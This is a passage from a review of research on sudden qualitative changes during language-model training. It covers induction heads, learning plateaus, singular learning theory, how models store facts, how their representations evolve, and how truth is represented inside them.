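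1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies into each position a record of the token just before it. The position of C now holds the information "preceded by B".
2. In the later layer, the induction head at the second B forms a query for positions preceded by B. The key at C matches, so the head copies C and raises its probability as the next token.

The method works for any A, B and C, including tokens that never occurred together in training. A table of common word pairs can't do that, so the circuit counts as a new algorithm.

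Language models can learn to predict B after A when A B appeared earlier in the text. According to Barez and colleagues, the models that Olsson and colleagues studied acquired this ability between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Earlier checkpoints relied on token frequencies, and the earlier A B did not improve their predictions. Olsson and colleagues tracked the change by subtracting the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th, which measures how much the extra context helps. This score shifted abruptly in the same window, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

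Olsson and colleagues checked whether the training schedule had caused the change. It didn't coincide with any planned adjustment to step size or weight decay, and small models trained on a different dataset went through it in the same way. They also compared predictions for the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the change. The predictions differed mostly at tokens that occur several times in the text. When a repeated token was followed by a different token the second time, the model's prediction got worse, as expected from a copying mechanism.

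None of this proves that the circuit caused the improvement during training. Deleting an induction head from a finished model shows only that the model now needs it. So Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to make the circuit easier to form. In their smeared-key experiment, each attention key also carries information from the position before, which is normally the job of a previous-token head, so a single layer is enough to form the circuit. One-layer models, which otherwise never develop this use of context, acquired it, and in deeper models the transition came earlier. This is good causal evidence, because making the mechanism easier to form changed when the ability appeared. The altered attention could have helped in other ways too, but it's hard to see why those would give one-layer models precisely the missing ability.

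Singh and colleagues showed that the sharp change can be the sum of many gradual ones. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Yin and Steinhardt that some induction heads later turn into "function vector" heads, which become the main contributors when a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Induction heads may therefore be a step toward the more general ability rather than its final mechanism. In some synthetic tasks, the ability to learn from context disappears while the training loss is still falling, so a single successful check partway through a run would have been misleading.

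### Why a mechanism with two parts starts slowly

An induction head and the previous-token head that supplies its keys contribute nothing to induction until they work together. The simplest mathematical model of learning with this kind of dependence is the deep linear network, which Saxe and colleagues analysed in 2014. It multiplies its input by one table of weights and then by another, with nothing in between. It can compute only what a single table could, but it learns very differently.

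Take one input and one output, joined by two weights $u$ and $v$ in a row. The network's overall strength is $a = uv$, and the data call for a strength of $s$. With a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-uv)^2$, gradient descent in very small steps gives

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = v\,(s-uv), \qquad \tau\frac{dv}{dt} = u\,(s-uv)$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other. If they start equal, the product obeys

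$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{2a(s-a)}{\tau}$$

While $a$ is tiny, so is its growth. It then grows exponentially, and levels off as it approaches $s$. From a starting value $a_0$, it reaches half its final height at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\frac{s-a_0}{a_0}$$

A larger network learns many input-output patterns, called modes, and under suitable starting conditions each follows this equation independently. A mode's strength $s$ reflects how much of the relation between inputs and outputs the mode accounts for. With $a_0 = 0.001$, a mode of strength 4 reaches half its final size at about $1.04\,\tau$ and a mode of strength 1 at about $3.45\,\tau$. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one is still below 1 per cent of its final size. The network therefore learns its modes one after another, with a plateau before each, although the equation contains no jump.

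The plateau comes from multiplying the weights together. With a single weight, the equation would be $da/dt = (s-a)/\tau$, and growth would be fastest at the start. The plateau's length also depends on the initial size. If $a_0$ is 0.000001 instead of 0.001, the mode of strength 1 reaches half height at $6.9\,\tau$, twice as late. Its climb from 10 to 90 per cent takes about $2.2\,\tau$ in both cases, so it looks more sudden after the longer wait.

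On a plateau of this kind, the network is near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat but slopes down in some direction. Researchers call the movement from one saddle point to the next saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The mathematics is exact for linear networks under its assumptions, and other networks also tend to learn simple functions before complex ones. The specialisation of attention heads may be a related process, but Barez and colleagues note that nobody has fully established the connection in realistic transformers. Induction heads, which rely on a two-part circuit, may form in a similar way. This would explain why the circuit appears late and fast, but the comparison is still only an analogy.

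### Accuracy against complexity

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, approaches the question from statistics. It applies to models in which many different weight settings compute the same function, as they do in neural networks. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, summarise the part that concerns sudden change. Instead of following one network through training, the theory considers all possible weight settings together and calculates how probable each region of them becomes as data accumulate. This is Bayesian inference. A region's free energy $F$ is the negative logarithm of its (unnormalised) probability, so regions with low free energy dominate. For $n$ examples,

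$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

where $L$ is the average loss of the best solution in the region and $\lambda$ measures that solution's complexity.

A complex solution might have a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one's and a $\lambda$ 20 higher. Its advantage in accuracy, $0.01n$, grows in proportion to the data, while its penalty, $20\log n$, grows ever more slowly.

| Examples | Accuracy advantage | Complexity penalty | Odds |
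|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 184.2 | Overwhelmingly for the simple solution |
| 19,000 | 190 | 197.0 | About 1,100 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 19,800 | 198 | 197.9 | Roughly even |
| 20,500 | 205 | 198.6 | About 600 to 1 for the complex solution |
| 40,000 | 400 | 211.9 | Overwhelmingly for the complex solution |

Increasing the data by 8 per cent, from 19,000 examples to 20,500, is enough to reverse the odds. Both terms change smoothly, but the reversal is sharp because the odds depend exponentially on the difference between the terms.

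The quantity $\lambda$, called the local learning coefficient, describes how fast the set of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the loss threshold $\varepsilon$ for counting as nearly optimal falls. If the loss near the best setting of a single weight $w$ is $w^2$, the weights with loss below $\varepsilon$ occupy a range of width $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, and $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the width is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda$ is 1/4. Making $\varepsilon$ ten thousand times smaller narrows the range a hundredfold in the $w^2$ case but only tenfold in the $w^4$ case. A solution with a low coefficient is simple in the sense that its weights can be imprecise without raising the loss much. For real networks, researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling weight settings close to the trained one.

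In the most thorough test, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied a toy model of superposition, in which networks represent six features with two numbers. Each feature corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and the tips of the arrows form regular polygons. The researchers catalogued 18 low-loss arrangements of these arrows. During training, the networks always paused at arrangements from the catalogue, and some moved through several, for example from a square to a pentagon. At these transitions the loss fell and the estimated coefficient rose, consistent with the theory.

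The researchers also tested the prediction about data directly. The pentagon has a coefficient of 7 and a loss of 0.0687, while the hexagon has a coefficient of 8.5 and a loss of 0.0482. With constant terms included, the theory predicts that the hexagon takes over at 601 examples. When the researchers sampled weight settings according to their probability, the changeover came at around 600. The theory forecast this qualitative change accurately, but the forecast required a complete list of the possible arrangements.

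The theory behind this result describes what happens as the number of examples grows, whereas in ordinary training the network changes over time. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that most of the theory's results are Bayesian and that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights. The idea that every transition during training has a Bayesian counterpart is a hypothesis. The toy networks didn't contradict it, but that is only weak evidence that it holds for a language model.

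Hoogland and colleagues (2025) applied the local learning coefficient to small transformers, including language models. These models first learned which words tend to follow each other in pairs, then longer word sequences, and then induction. The trend in the estimated coefficient changed when such steps occurred. The coefficient is useful because researchers can compute it without knowing in advance which mechanism to look for. Wang and colleagues (2025) later estimated it for each attention head separately. In a two-layer model, heads of the same type followed similar curves, and the researchers used the method to find a previously undescribed circuit for common word groups. But the method takes a lot of computation and has so far worked only on toy models. Barez and colleagues add that researchers have matched changes in the coefficient to known events after training, and that no one has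 yet used it to predict a transition.

### How much data a feature needs

Newer theory can predict when a feature becomes learnable, at least for very simple networks. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) consider inputs of $d$ random numbers, with labels that depend on only a few hidden directions in the input. The network has to find those directions from $n$ examples. Learnability depends on the ratio $\delta = n/d$.

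Some directions are easy to learn and take only a few steps of gradient descent, while others are hard. Suppose the label is $z^2$, where $z$ is the input's position along a single hidden direction. An input and its mirror image then have the same label, so the inputs with any given label average to zero. The slope of the loss depends on these averages, so it contains almost no information about the hidden direction. Montanari and Wang prove that, as $n$ and $d$ grow large, no fixed number of steps is enough to find a hard direction. Meanwhile, the network fits accidental features of the training data.

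After that, the network's progress depends on the curvature of the loss, which is described by the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. A negative eigenvalue of the Hessian marks a direction in which the loss curves downwards. Above a critical value of $\delta$, a negative eigenvalue separates from the rest, and the network can escape along its direction, which partly lines up with the direction of the hidden feature. Below the critical value, after enough early steps, no direction of curvature contains any information about the hidden feature.

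For a single neuron with a standard activation function and labels of $z^2$, the predicted threshold is about 6.0 examples per input number, or around 6,000 examples for 1,000 input numbers. The best efficient algorithm needs only about 500, which means that much of the difficulty comes from how this network learns. With another activation function, the threshold falls to about 3.6. Montanari and Wang ran 60 trials at each setting, with between 1,000 and 4,000 input numbers, and found that near the predicted thresholds the success rate jumped from almost zero to almost one.

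The theory also explains grokking without invoking weight decay or a cleanup stage. In one set of runs with 5,000 input numbers, the neuron learned nothing useful at a ratio of 5. At 10, training loss fell first and the hidden direction emerged only after about 300 steps. At 15 the delay was about 100 steps, and at 50 the neuron learned rapidly, with hardly any gap between training and test loss. The delay grows near the threshold because the helpful direction of curvature barely stands out from the others. Power and colleagues had seen the same pattern on their arithmetic tables, where slightly less data made the delay much longer.

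This is close to what physicists mean by a phase transition, with a control parameter ($\delta$), an order parameter (the match between learned and hidden directions) and a limit of infinite size. But the proof covers only the change in the Hessian early in training. Only a heuristic argument and simulations support the claim that this change determines whether the network eventually learns the feature. Calculating the threshold also requires knowing the hidden rule, which a developer training a language model doesn't know.

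### What changes in large-scale pretraining

Grokking experiments differ from the pretraining of a large language model in the size of the dataset, the strength of weight decay and the number of passes over the data. Barez and colleagues conclude that no study has shown that the existing quantitative results transfer directly to pretraining. The number of passes is probably the most important difference. Nanda and colleagues' network trained on the same 3,800 or so pairs thousands of times, which let it memorise them and stay at near-zero training loss while a better solution developed. Montanari and Wang note that if every example is new, the gap between training and test performance vanishes. A model that sees most of its text only once or a few times therefore has much less room for grokking in the original sense.

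A plateau followed by a rapid rise can occur without a gap between training and test performance. The equation for a mode of strength $s$ does not distinguish between training and test data, and induction heads form during ordinary language-model pretraining. These rises are harder to see in large models, which learn many modes and circuits of different strengths whose separate rises can add up to a smooth loss curve. The quantisation model of scaling builds on this idea. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to understand one circuit in a one-layer network trained on a single task, and their progress measures apply only to that task.

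## Knowledge: from word statistics to stored facts and concepts

Modular addition follows a rule, so a network can replace its memorized answers with an algorithm, but most facts have no such rule. Nothing in Marie Curie's name implies that she was born in Warsaw, for example, so a model has to store that fact in its weights. A phase shift in factual knowledge is therefore a change in how the model stores and retrieves facts.

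*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge as information that a model has stored about its training data, independent of how that information was worded. A model that completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France" may only be repeating a common phrase. If it has stored the fact, it can also use it in a sentence that wasn't in its training data. The definition doesn't require the information to be true.

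### Learning facts about invented people

To test for knowledge in this sense, Zucchet and colleagues trained a transformer with 44 million weights on short biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six random attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, so the model couldn't infer one fact from another. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates. For each person, the researchers used 20 in training and kept five for testing, so a model that had only memorised sentences would fail.

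They also calculated the lowest average loss a model could reach over the six attributes without information about any individual. For example, there were 800 possible birthplaces, so a model that gives each the same probability has a loss of $\ln 800$, or about 6.7, on the birthplace. A model whose average loss is below this baseline has learned something about particular people.

Training went through three phases. First, the model quickly learned which values each attribute can take, which brought its loss down to the baseline. The loss then plateaued for a long time. Finally, the model began to connect names with attributes, and its accuracy rose from near zero. Doubling the number of people almost doubled the length of the plateau. The same phases appeared in models of up to 400 million weights, and even in a recurrent network, which doesn't use attention to combine words.

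Earlier research had already worked out roughly how a trained transformer recalls such a fact:

1. An early attention layer combines the parts of the name into one representation, at the position of the last name.
2. The MLP layers use this representation to look up what the weights store about the person, and add it to the residual stream.
3. A late attention layer copies the relevant item, such as the birthplace, to the position where the model has to predict it.

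The model can hardly learn the facts until the third step works. Backpropagation carries the error in predicting "Shanghai" back along the attention connections. If the model attends mainly to the words "is a native of", little of that error reaches the name, where the lookup has to happen.

To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues trained a model, saved checkpoints, and then trained a new model from the same initial weights, forcing it to use the attention patterns of a chosen checkpoint. Patterns from later in the plateau made learning faster, and patterns from after the plateau eliminated the plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the model was then attending to the type of attribute and ignoring the name.

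This is a phase shift, because the model acquires a new algorithm. Before the plateau, it makes the same prediction for everybody, based on the type of attribute, and afterwards its prediction depends on the person's name. The retrieval circuit forms while the loss is flat, so the loss starts to fall only when much of the qualitative change is over. Storing facts about more people after that is growth rather than another phase shift, because the model is using the same algorithm.

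### How the data set the length of the plateau

Real text mentions some people far more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues imitated this by making the probability that the $i$-th person appears proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0$, everyone is equally common. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the first person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth, and with $\alpha = 1$, the first appears a thousand times as often.

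Some imbalance shortened the plateau. The model can build its retrieval circuit from the few people who appear often in the training data, and the circuit then works for the others. In runs of 16,000 steps, the plateau was shortest with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8, however many people there were. A stronger imbalance lengthened the plateau again, probably because the model overfitted to the most common names. But with imbalanced data, the model learns about rare people slowly once the circuit exists. Training on a small group first and on everyone afterwards avoided much of this trade-off, and the model had learned more by the end.

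The length of the plateau depended more on the data than on the size of the model, so a forecast based on size alone could be badly wrong if the developer changes the mix of training text. Zucchet and colleagues also suggest that some abilities that seem to emerge with size may come from the longer training that larger models tend to get.

As a side effect, the new mechanism produces one kind of hallucination. Before the third phase, the model spreads its prediction for an unfamiliar name across all the cities, which is the best it can do without information about the person. Once it begins to recall facts, it also begins to make confident wrong predictions about people who were not in its training data, although it is less confident about them than about people who were.

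When the model was trained further on facts about new people, it lost much of its knowledge about the original people within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, and a small network without attention showed the same losses. It seems that the new facts overwrote the old ones while the retrieval circuit stayed intact. A model can therefore lose a great deal of knowledge without a phase shift.

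These results come from one artificial task, and most of the experiments used a single seed. In ordinary pretraining, such plateaus may not be visible in the total loss. Zucchet and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues of a larger language model, in which each encounter with a fact raised its probability a little and the model then gradually forgot it. Learning looks smoother there, but the model would show no plateau if it had already formed retrieval circuits.

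### Collapse, expansion and compression

Ordinary pretraining also seems to produce word statistics before facts. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference of 2025, followed the overall shape of models' representations through training. They ran 15,000 web texts through each checkpoint and recorded the last layer's activation at the final token. They then calculated the effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions these activations use. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance that lies along the $i$-th independent direction,

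$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

For variances of 7, 1 and 1, this gives about 2.0. Song and colleagues' formula gave 1.6, because it counts weak directions for less.

Li and colleagues found the same sequence in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion weights and in two OLMo-2 models, with 1 and 7 billion:

| Phase | Effective rank | What happens to performance |
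|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Falls fast while the developers are still raising the step size | Loss drops steeply |
| Expansion | Grows two- to threefold | Predictions come to match the frequencies of short phrases |
| Compression | Falls again as variance concentrates in the strongest directions | Accuracy on trivia questions rises sharply |

The loss fell almost steadily throughout and did not show these phases. An early OLMo-2 7B checkpoint, at step 1,000, continued prompts by repeating phrases such as "very large".

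Li and colleagues measured how closely a model followed phrase frequencies by comparing its probabilities with those of a lookup table. The table finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever usually came next. In the Pythia models they tested, agreement with the table peaked late in the expansion. Scores on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, began to rise sharply at about that point, while scores on SciQ, which has multiple-choice science questions, improved through both phases. Li and colleagues think the difference arises because TriviaQA needs information from further back in the text. Scoring may also explain some of it, since SciQ offers four options and TriviaQA requires the model to produce the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues showed how easily strict scoring can make steady improvement look like a jump.

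A toy model suggests why the sequence occurs. The model produces it only when some tokens are much more common than others and the representation has fewer dimensions than there are tokens. Both conditions hold for language models. Training separates the common tokens first, and the space expands. The rare tokens must then share directions with the common ones. Strong directions grow faster than weak ones, which concentrates the variance and lowers the effective rank. When Li and colleagues removed either condition, the space expanded and levelled off without compressing.

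As with Song and colleagues' measures, drift between checkpoints cannot explain the phases. But a model that uses twice as many dimensions as before may have gained new features, which would be a change of kind, or may only be using its old ones more evenly. The effective rank is the same in both cases. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, and on this evidence alone the three phases are best treated as growth and reorganisation that might contain phase shifts.

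Post-training changed the geometry again. Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, a model built on Llama-3.1-8B, through three stages. The effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and again during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It then fell during reinforcement learning with automatic checks. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than its predecessor when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. Reinforcement learning had made good answers more likely but narrowed the range of solutions the model tried. This looks like a change of degree.

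Two papers from 2026 partly support this. *Learning is Forgetting* studies OLMo2 and finished models from six families. It describes pretraining as a form of compression and suggests that post-training mostly edits the information a model contains. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, a 28-layer network trained from random weights on time series went through a collapse and then an expansion, so these two phases may not depend on language.

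*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) gives good reason not to use effective rank as a score for how much a model has learned. Among OLMo models with 28 million weights and nearly the same loss, effective rank ranged from 40 to 80, and many models with a high rank performed poorly. The paper appears to measure the rank of a weight matrix rather than of activations, so it doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues. No one seems to have repeated the full three-phase analysis on an open model with more than 12 billion weights.

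### Following features from checkpoint to checkpoint

Finding out whether new concepts appear requires tracking individual features. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint gives a separate list of features every time, with no reliable way to match them. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, solved this with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that uses one shared list for all the checkpoints. It approximates the activation $a$ of checkpoint $\theta$ on input $x$ as

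$$a^{\theta}(x) \approx b^{\theta} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\theta}$$

where $b^{\theta}$ is a constant for that checkpoint. The number $f_i(x)$ is how active feature $i$ is on this input, and it is shared by all checkpoints. The vector $d_i^{\theta}$ belongs to one checkpoint. Its direction shows how that checkpoint represents the feature, and its length shows how strongly. Training penalises length, so a feature that a checkpoint lacks gets a vector close to zero there. As a check, Ge and colleagues fitted ordinary probes at each checkpoint and found that the probes made fewer errors where the vectors were longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between error and length.

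They applied the method to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features were already there in the random starting weights. These weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training. Some formed gradually and some abruptly.

Most of the new features lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints, which is close to the maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000. Ge and colleagues sampled the early steps closely, so even if such a feature survives to the end of training, it is present at only 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66 per cent.

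Simple features tended to appear first. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features for induction and wider context appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The tendency was weaker in a random sample of 100 features from the smaller model, where the correlation between a feature's complexity, as rated by Claude Sonnet 4, and when it peaked was 0.31.

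Before step 1,000, the models mainly learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Ge and colleagues therefore divide pretraining into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase. The transition between them can reasonably be called a phase shift, because probes can read the new features only after they form, and because the model uses them. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to match the verb to "teachers", not "desk". Removing a few dozen features destroyed this ability, and keeping only those features preserved it. Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark where a phrase like "near the desk" ends. Three features were each the largest contributor at some point, but that alone is not a qualitative change.

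The features' directions also turned sharply around step 1,000, ending up almost at right angles to their earlier directions, and then rotated slowly. A probe fitted at step 512 would be useless by step 2,000, but one fitted at step 2,000 might still partly work at the end of training. However, a rotation alone doesn't count as a new geometry, and the early directions may not mean much because most of these features barely existed before step 1,000.

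*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied the same kind of tool to Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. Features for grammatical categories replaced features that detect particular tokens, and this shift continued after accuracy had levelled off. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports that features for particular subjects appear at identifiable points in training and at identifiable model sizes.

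The most relevant follow-up from 2026, *Features have life history. And we should care*, again used small models. It found that features in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M appeared and disappeared about 40 times faster in the first 1 per cent of training than later. By the end of that period, a group of about 50 features was largely fixed. Removing the whole group did far more harm than removing the same number of other features. This agrees well with Ge and colleagues on the timing, but both studies rely on Pythia models, which are trained on the same data in the same order. A larger model from another family would be a much better test.

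### Moving away from human readers

The features that Ge and colleagues describe, such as plural nouns, are ones that people recognise. Yet after a certain point, a model that acquires them seems to process text less like human readers do.

People read unexpected words more slowly. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, which is the same quantity as a language model's loss on that word. A model's losses can therefore be used to predict where readers will slow down. Earlier studies found that Pythia's predictions of reading times improve for about the first 2 billion tokens of training and then get worse, even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text.

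Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, suspected that the turning point depended less on the number of tokens than on attention heads. At about that time, some heads become induction heads and others begin to follow grammatical links between words. Pythia reaches 2 billion tokens at about step 1,000, so the two explanations are hard to separate. They therefore trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes, which changed the number of tokens the models needed before their heads specialised. The point of best fit to human readers shifted with the timing of this specialisation in three of four reading-time datasets. The exception, MECO, contains known errors. A model with no attention layers showed no decline in fit.

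A plausible reason is that the model starts to use its context better than people can. If a rare surname appears twice, several pages apart, a model with induction heads may easily predict the second occurrence, while a human reader may well have forgotten the first and slow down again.

The specialised heads do not seem to directly cause the decline in fit to human readers. Aoyama and Wilcox switched off heads one at a time and tested whether a head's specialisation correlated with its effect on the fit. None of the 200 correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests. They then trained two-layer models with a penalty on specialised attention. Penalising attention along grammatical links generally gave the finished model a better fit, while penalising copying gave mixed results. The fit of many penalised models still declined somewhat. The best explanation is probably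 that specialisation changes what the model learns afterwards, but the evidence comes from very small models and English text.

The specialisation of the heads is a phase shift because it gives the model new ways to use context. The model's fit to human reading times then declines gradually, which need not involve another phase shift. Reading times reflect only how people get through a text word by word, and reveal little about the concepts they use to understand it. So Pythia can become worse at predicting reading times from about step 1,000 while acquiring features that people find easy to interpret.

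## Beliefs: what a model takes to be true, about the world and about itself

A model can store a claim without taking it to be true. Its training text includes histories of the moon landing and web pages that call the landing a hoax, and it must know both accounts to predict both kinds of text well. The model has a belief about the landing only if something inside it marks one account as true and the other as false, and that mark affects what the model writes. A model's beliefs can therefore change while its knowledge stays the same.

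### When an internal state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. *Accuracy.* A probe that reads the representation gives the right answer to questions the model should be able to answer, such as whether Paris is in France. Disputed questions, such as whether people have free will, don't count.
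2. *Coherence.* Rewording a sentence leaves the reading unchanged, negating it reverses the reading, and the same probe works on compound sentences.
3. *Uniformity.* The same way of reading truth works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
4. *Use.* The model relies on the representation when it produces output. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella on a rainy day.

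A probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence that it detects truth, because on any set of uncontroversial statements truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Azaria and Mitchell used no negated statements with their probes. When Levinstein and Herrmann re-examined the probes and added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy dropped from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent.

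The failure partly depends on which layer the probe reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes fitted on simple statements are almost perfect on them from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they get negated statements systematically backwards, classing true ones as false. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe works on both. A plausible explanation is that early layers represent whether words such as "Paris" and "France" belong together, and later layers add the effect of "not".

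Coherence alone isn't enough either. A method called contrast-consistent search fits a probe without labels, by appending "Yes" and "No" to each statement and looking for a direction on which the two readings, $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$, behave like probabilities of opposite claims. It minimises

$$\big(p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\big)^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2$$

The first term is zero when the readings add up to one, and the second is zero when at least one of them is zero. But the property "most Westerners believe this" also gives consistent answers, so the method may find that property instead of truth. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applied the method to 16 models and checked whether the readings stayed consistent between opposed statements, some of which differed only by the word "not". The readings were more stable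 in models with instruction tuning, a form of post-training. The statements were harmful or safe claims about social groups rather than plain facts, so the probes may have detected something closer to approval than to belief.

### Objections to the word, and evidence from behaviour

Some critics reject the word "belief" altogether. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the system achieves it. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. The reply counters the claim that models can't have beliefs, but it doesn't show that they do.

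Another objection is that models work very differently from people. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, which store sentences in memory and act on them, have beliefs according to a wide range of theories. They may not have beliefs under psychofunctionalism, which defines belief by its role in human psychology, because their internal make-up differs so much from ours.

Other philosophers think the four conditions are too strict. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a definition by Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes a claim if it consistently affirms it when asked directly. This makes beliefs easy to measure, but a model that lies consistently would count as believing its lies.

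In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) devised a more demanding behavioural test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of deception, and social science experiments with an unknown result. They asked 16 questions about each case. One asked for a probability, and others asked for decisions that should depend on it. For example, a bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above a third. The same threshold applies to a decision where a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

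Smolin and Wilder assumed that all 16 answers depended on a single number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. They estimated that number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often acted only at a higher probability when the same decision was presented as a bet. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all of this and still deny that the models believe anything.

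The study compares finished models from different developers, so it can't show when in training this coherence appears or whether it appears suddenly. It does show that some beliefs form after training. When two models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning they happened to produce. Only the part that stays the same across runs can be evidence of a change in the weights.

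### Why predicting text might require a truth signal

Pretraining rewards predicting false sentences as much as true ones, so it's puzzling that models represent truth at all. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation, the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore lower its loss by giving the second a higher probability.

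They checked the hypothesis on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as having happened or not. About 2.1 per cent of the events with a definite label were false. If false events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was about twice that, 0.09 per cent. This supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because the labels record whether an event happened according to the article. An accurate report that a minister did not resign contains a false event, so the clustering of false events doesn't necessarily mean that false statements cluster too.

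To isolate the effect, Ravfogel and colleagues built a task with four-token sequences, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$. Here $x$ and $x'$ are subjects, such as countries, and $y$ and $y'$ are their attributes, such as capitals. Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability $\rho$, both attributes in a sequence are correct, and otherwise both are random. The two kinds of sequence don't differ in style, so the model can distinguish them only by comparing the first attribute with what it has memorised about the first subject.

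The benefit of doing so can be calculated. Suppose there are very many possible attributes and the model has memorised the correct ones. If it doesn't track whether the sequence is true, its best prediction for $y'$ gives the correct attribute a probability of about $\rho$ and spreads the remaining $1-\rho$ over all the others. Compared with a model that does track truth, this costs an extra $-\log_2 \rho$ bits on true sequences and an extra $-\log_2(1-\rho)$ on false ones. The average is

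$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is at most 1 bit, at $\rho = 0.5$, and falls to 0.72 bits at 0.8 and about 0.08 bits at 0.99. With 512 attributes and $\rho = 0.99$, memorising the facts lowers the loss on the last token by nearly 9 bits, more than a hundred times as much. That probably helps explain why the networks learned the facts first.

### How normalisation makes truth readable

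Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a one-layer transformer can compute the truth signal. Their explanation depends on layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers that rescales each activation to a fixed length. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the first number in the activation is a constant. France adds 1 to the second number and Paris subtracts 1 from it, while Italy and Rome do the same to the third number.

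| Statement | Before normalisation | Length | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris (true) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Italy, Rome (true) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| France, Rome (false) | (1, 1, −1) | 1.73 | (0.58, 0.58, −0.58) |
| Italy, Paris (false) | (1, −1, 1) | 1.73 | (0.58, −0.58, 0.58) |

A subject and its correct attribute cancel out, so true statements have shorter activations than false ones. No linear probe can use this difference before normalisation, because the two true activations add up to (2, 0, 0) and so do the two false ones. Any weighted sum therefore gives both pairs the same total score, so it can't be high for both true statements and low for both false ones. Normalisation divides each activation by its length. The first number, which was 1 in every statement, stays at 1 in the true ones and shrinks to 0.58 in the false ones, so a probe that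 reads only that number can separate them perfectly.

The same step also lets the network use the truth signal without a separate component for doing so. After a true statement, the score of the correct second attribute is divided by a smaller length, so the score is larger and the prediction is more confident. After a false statement, the prediction is flatter.

### Truth encoding long after memorisation

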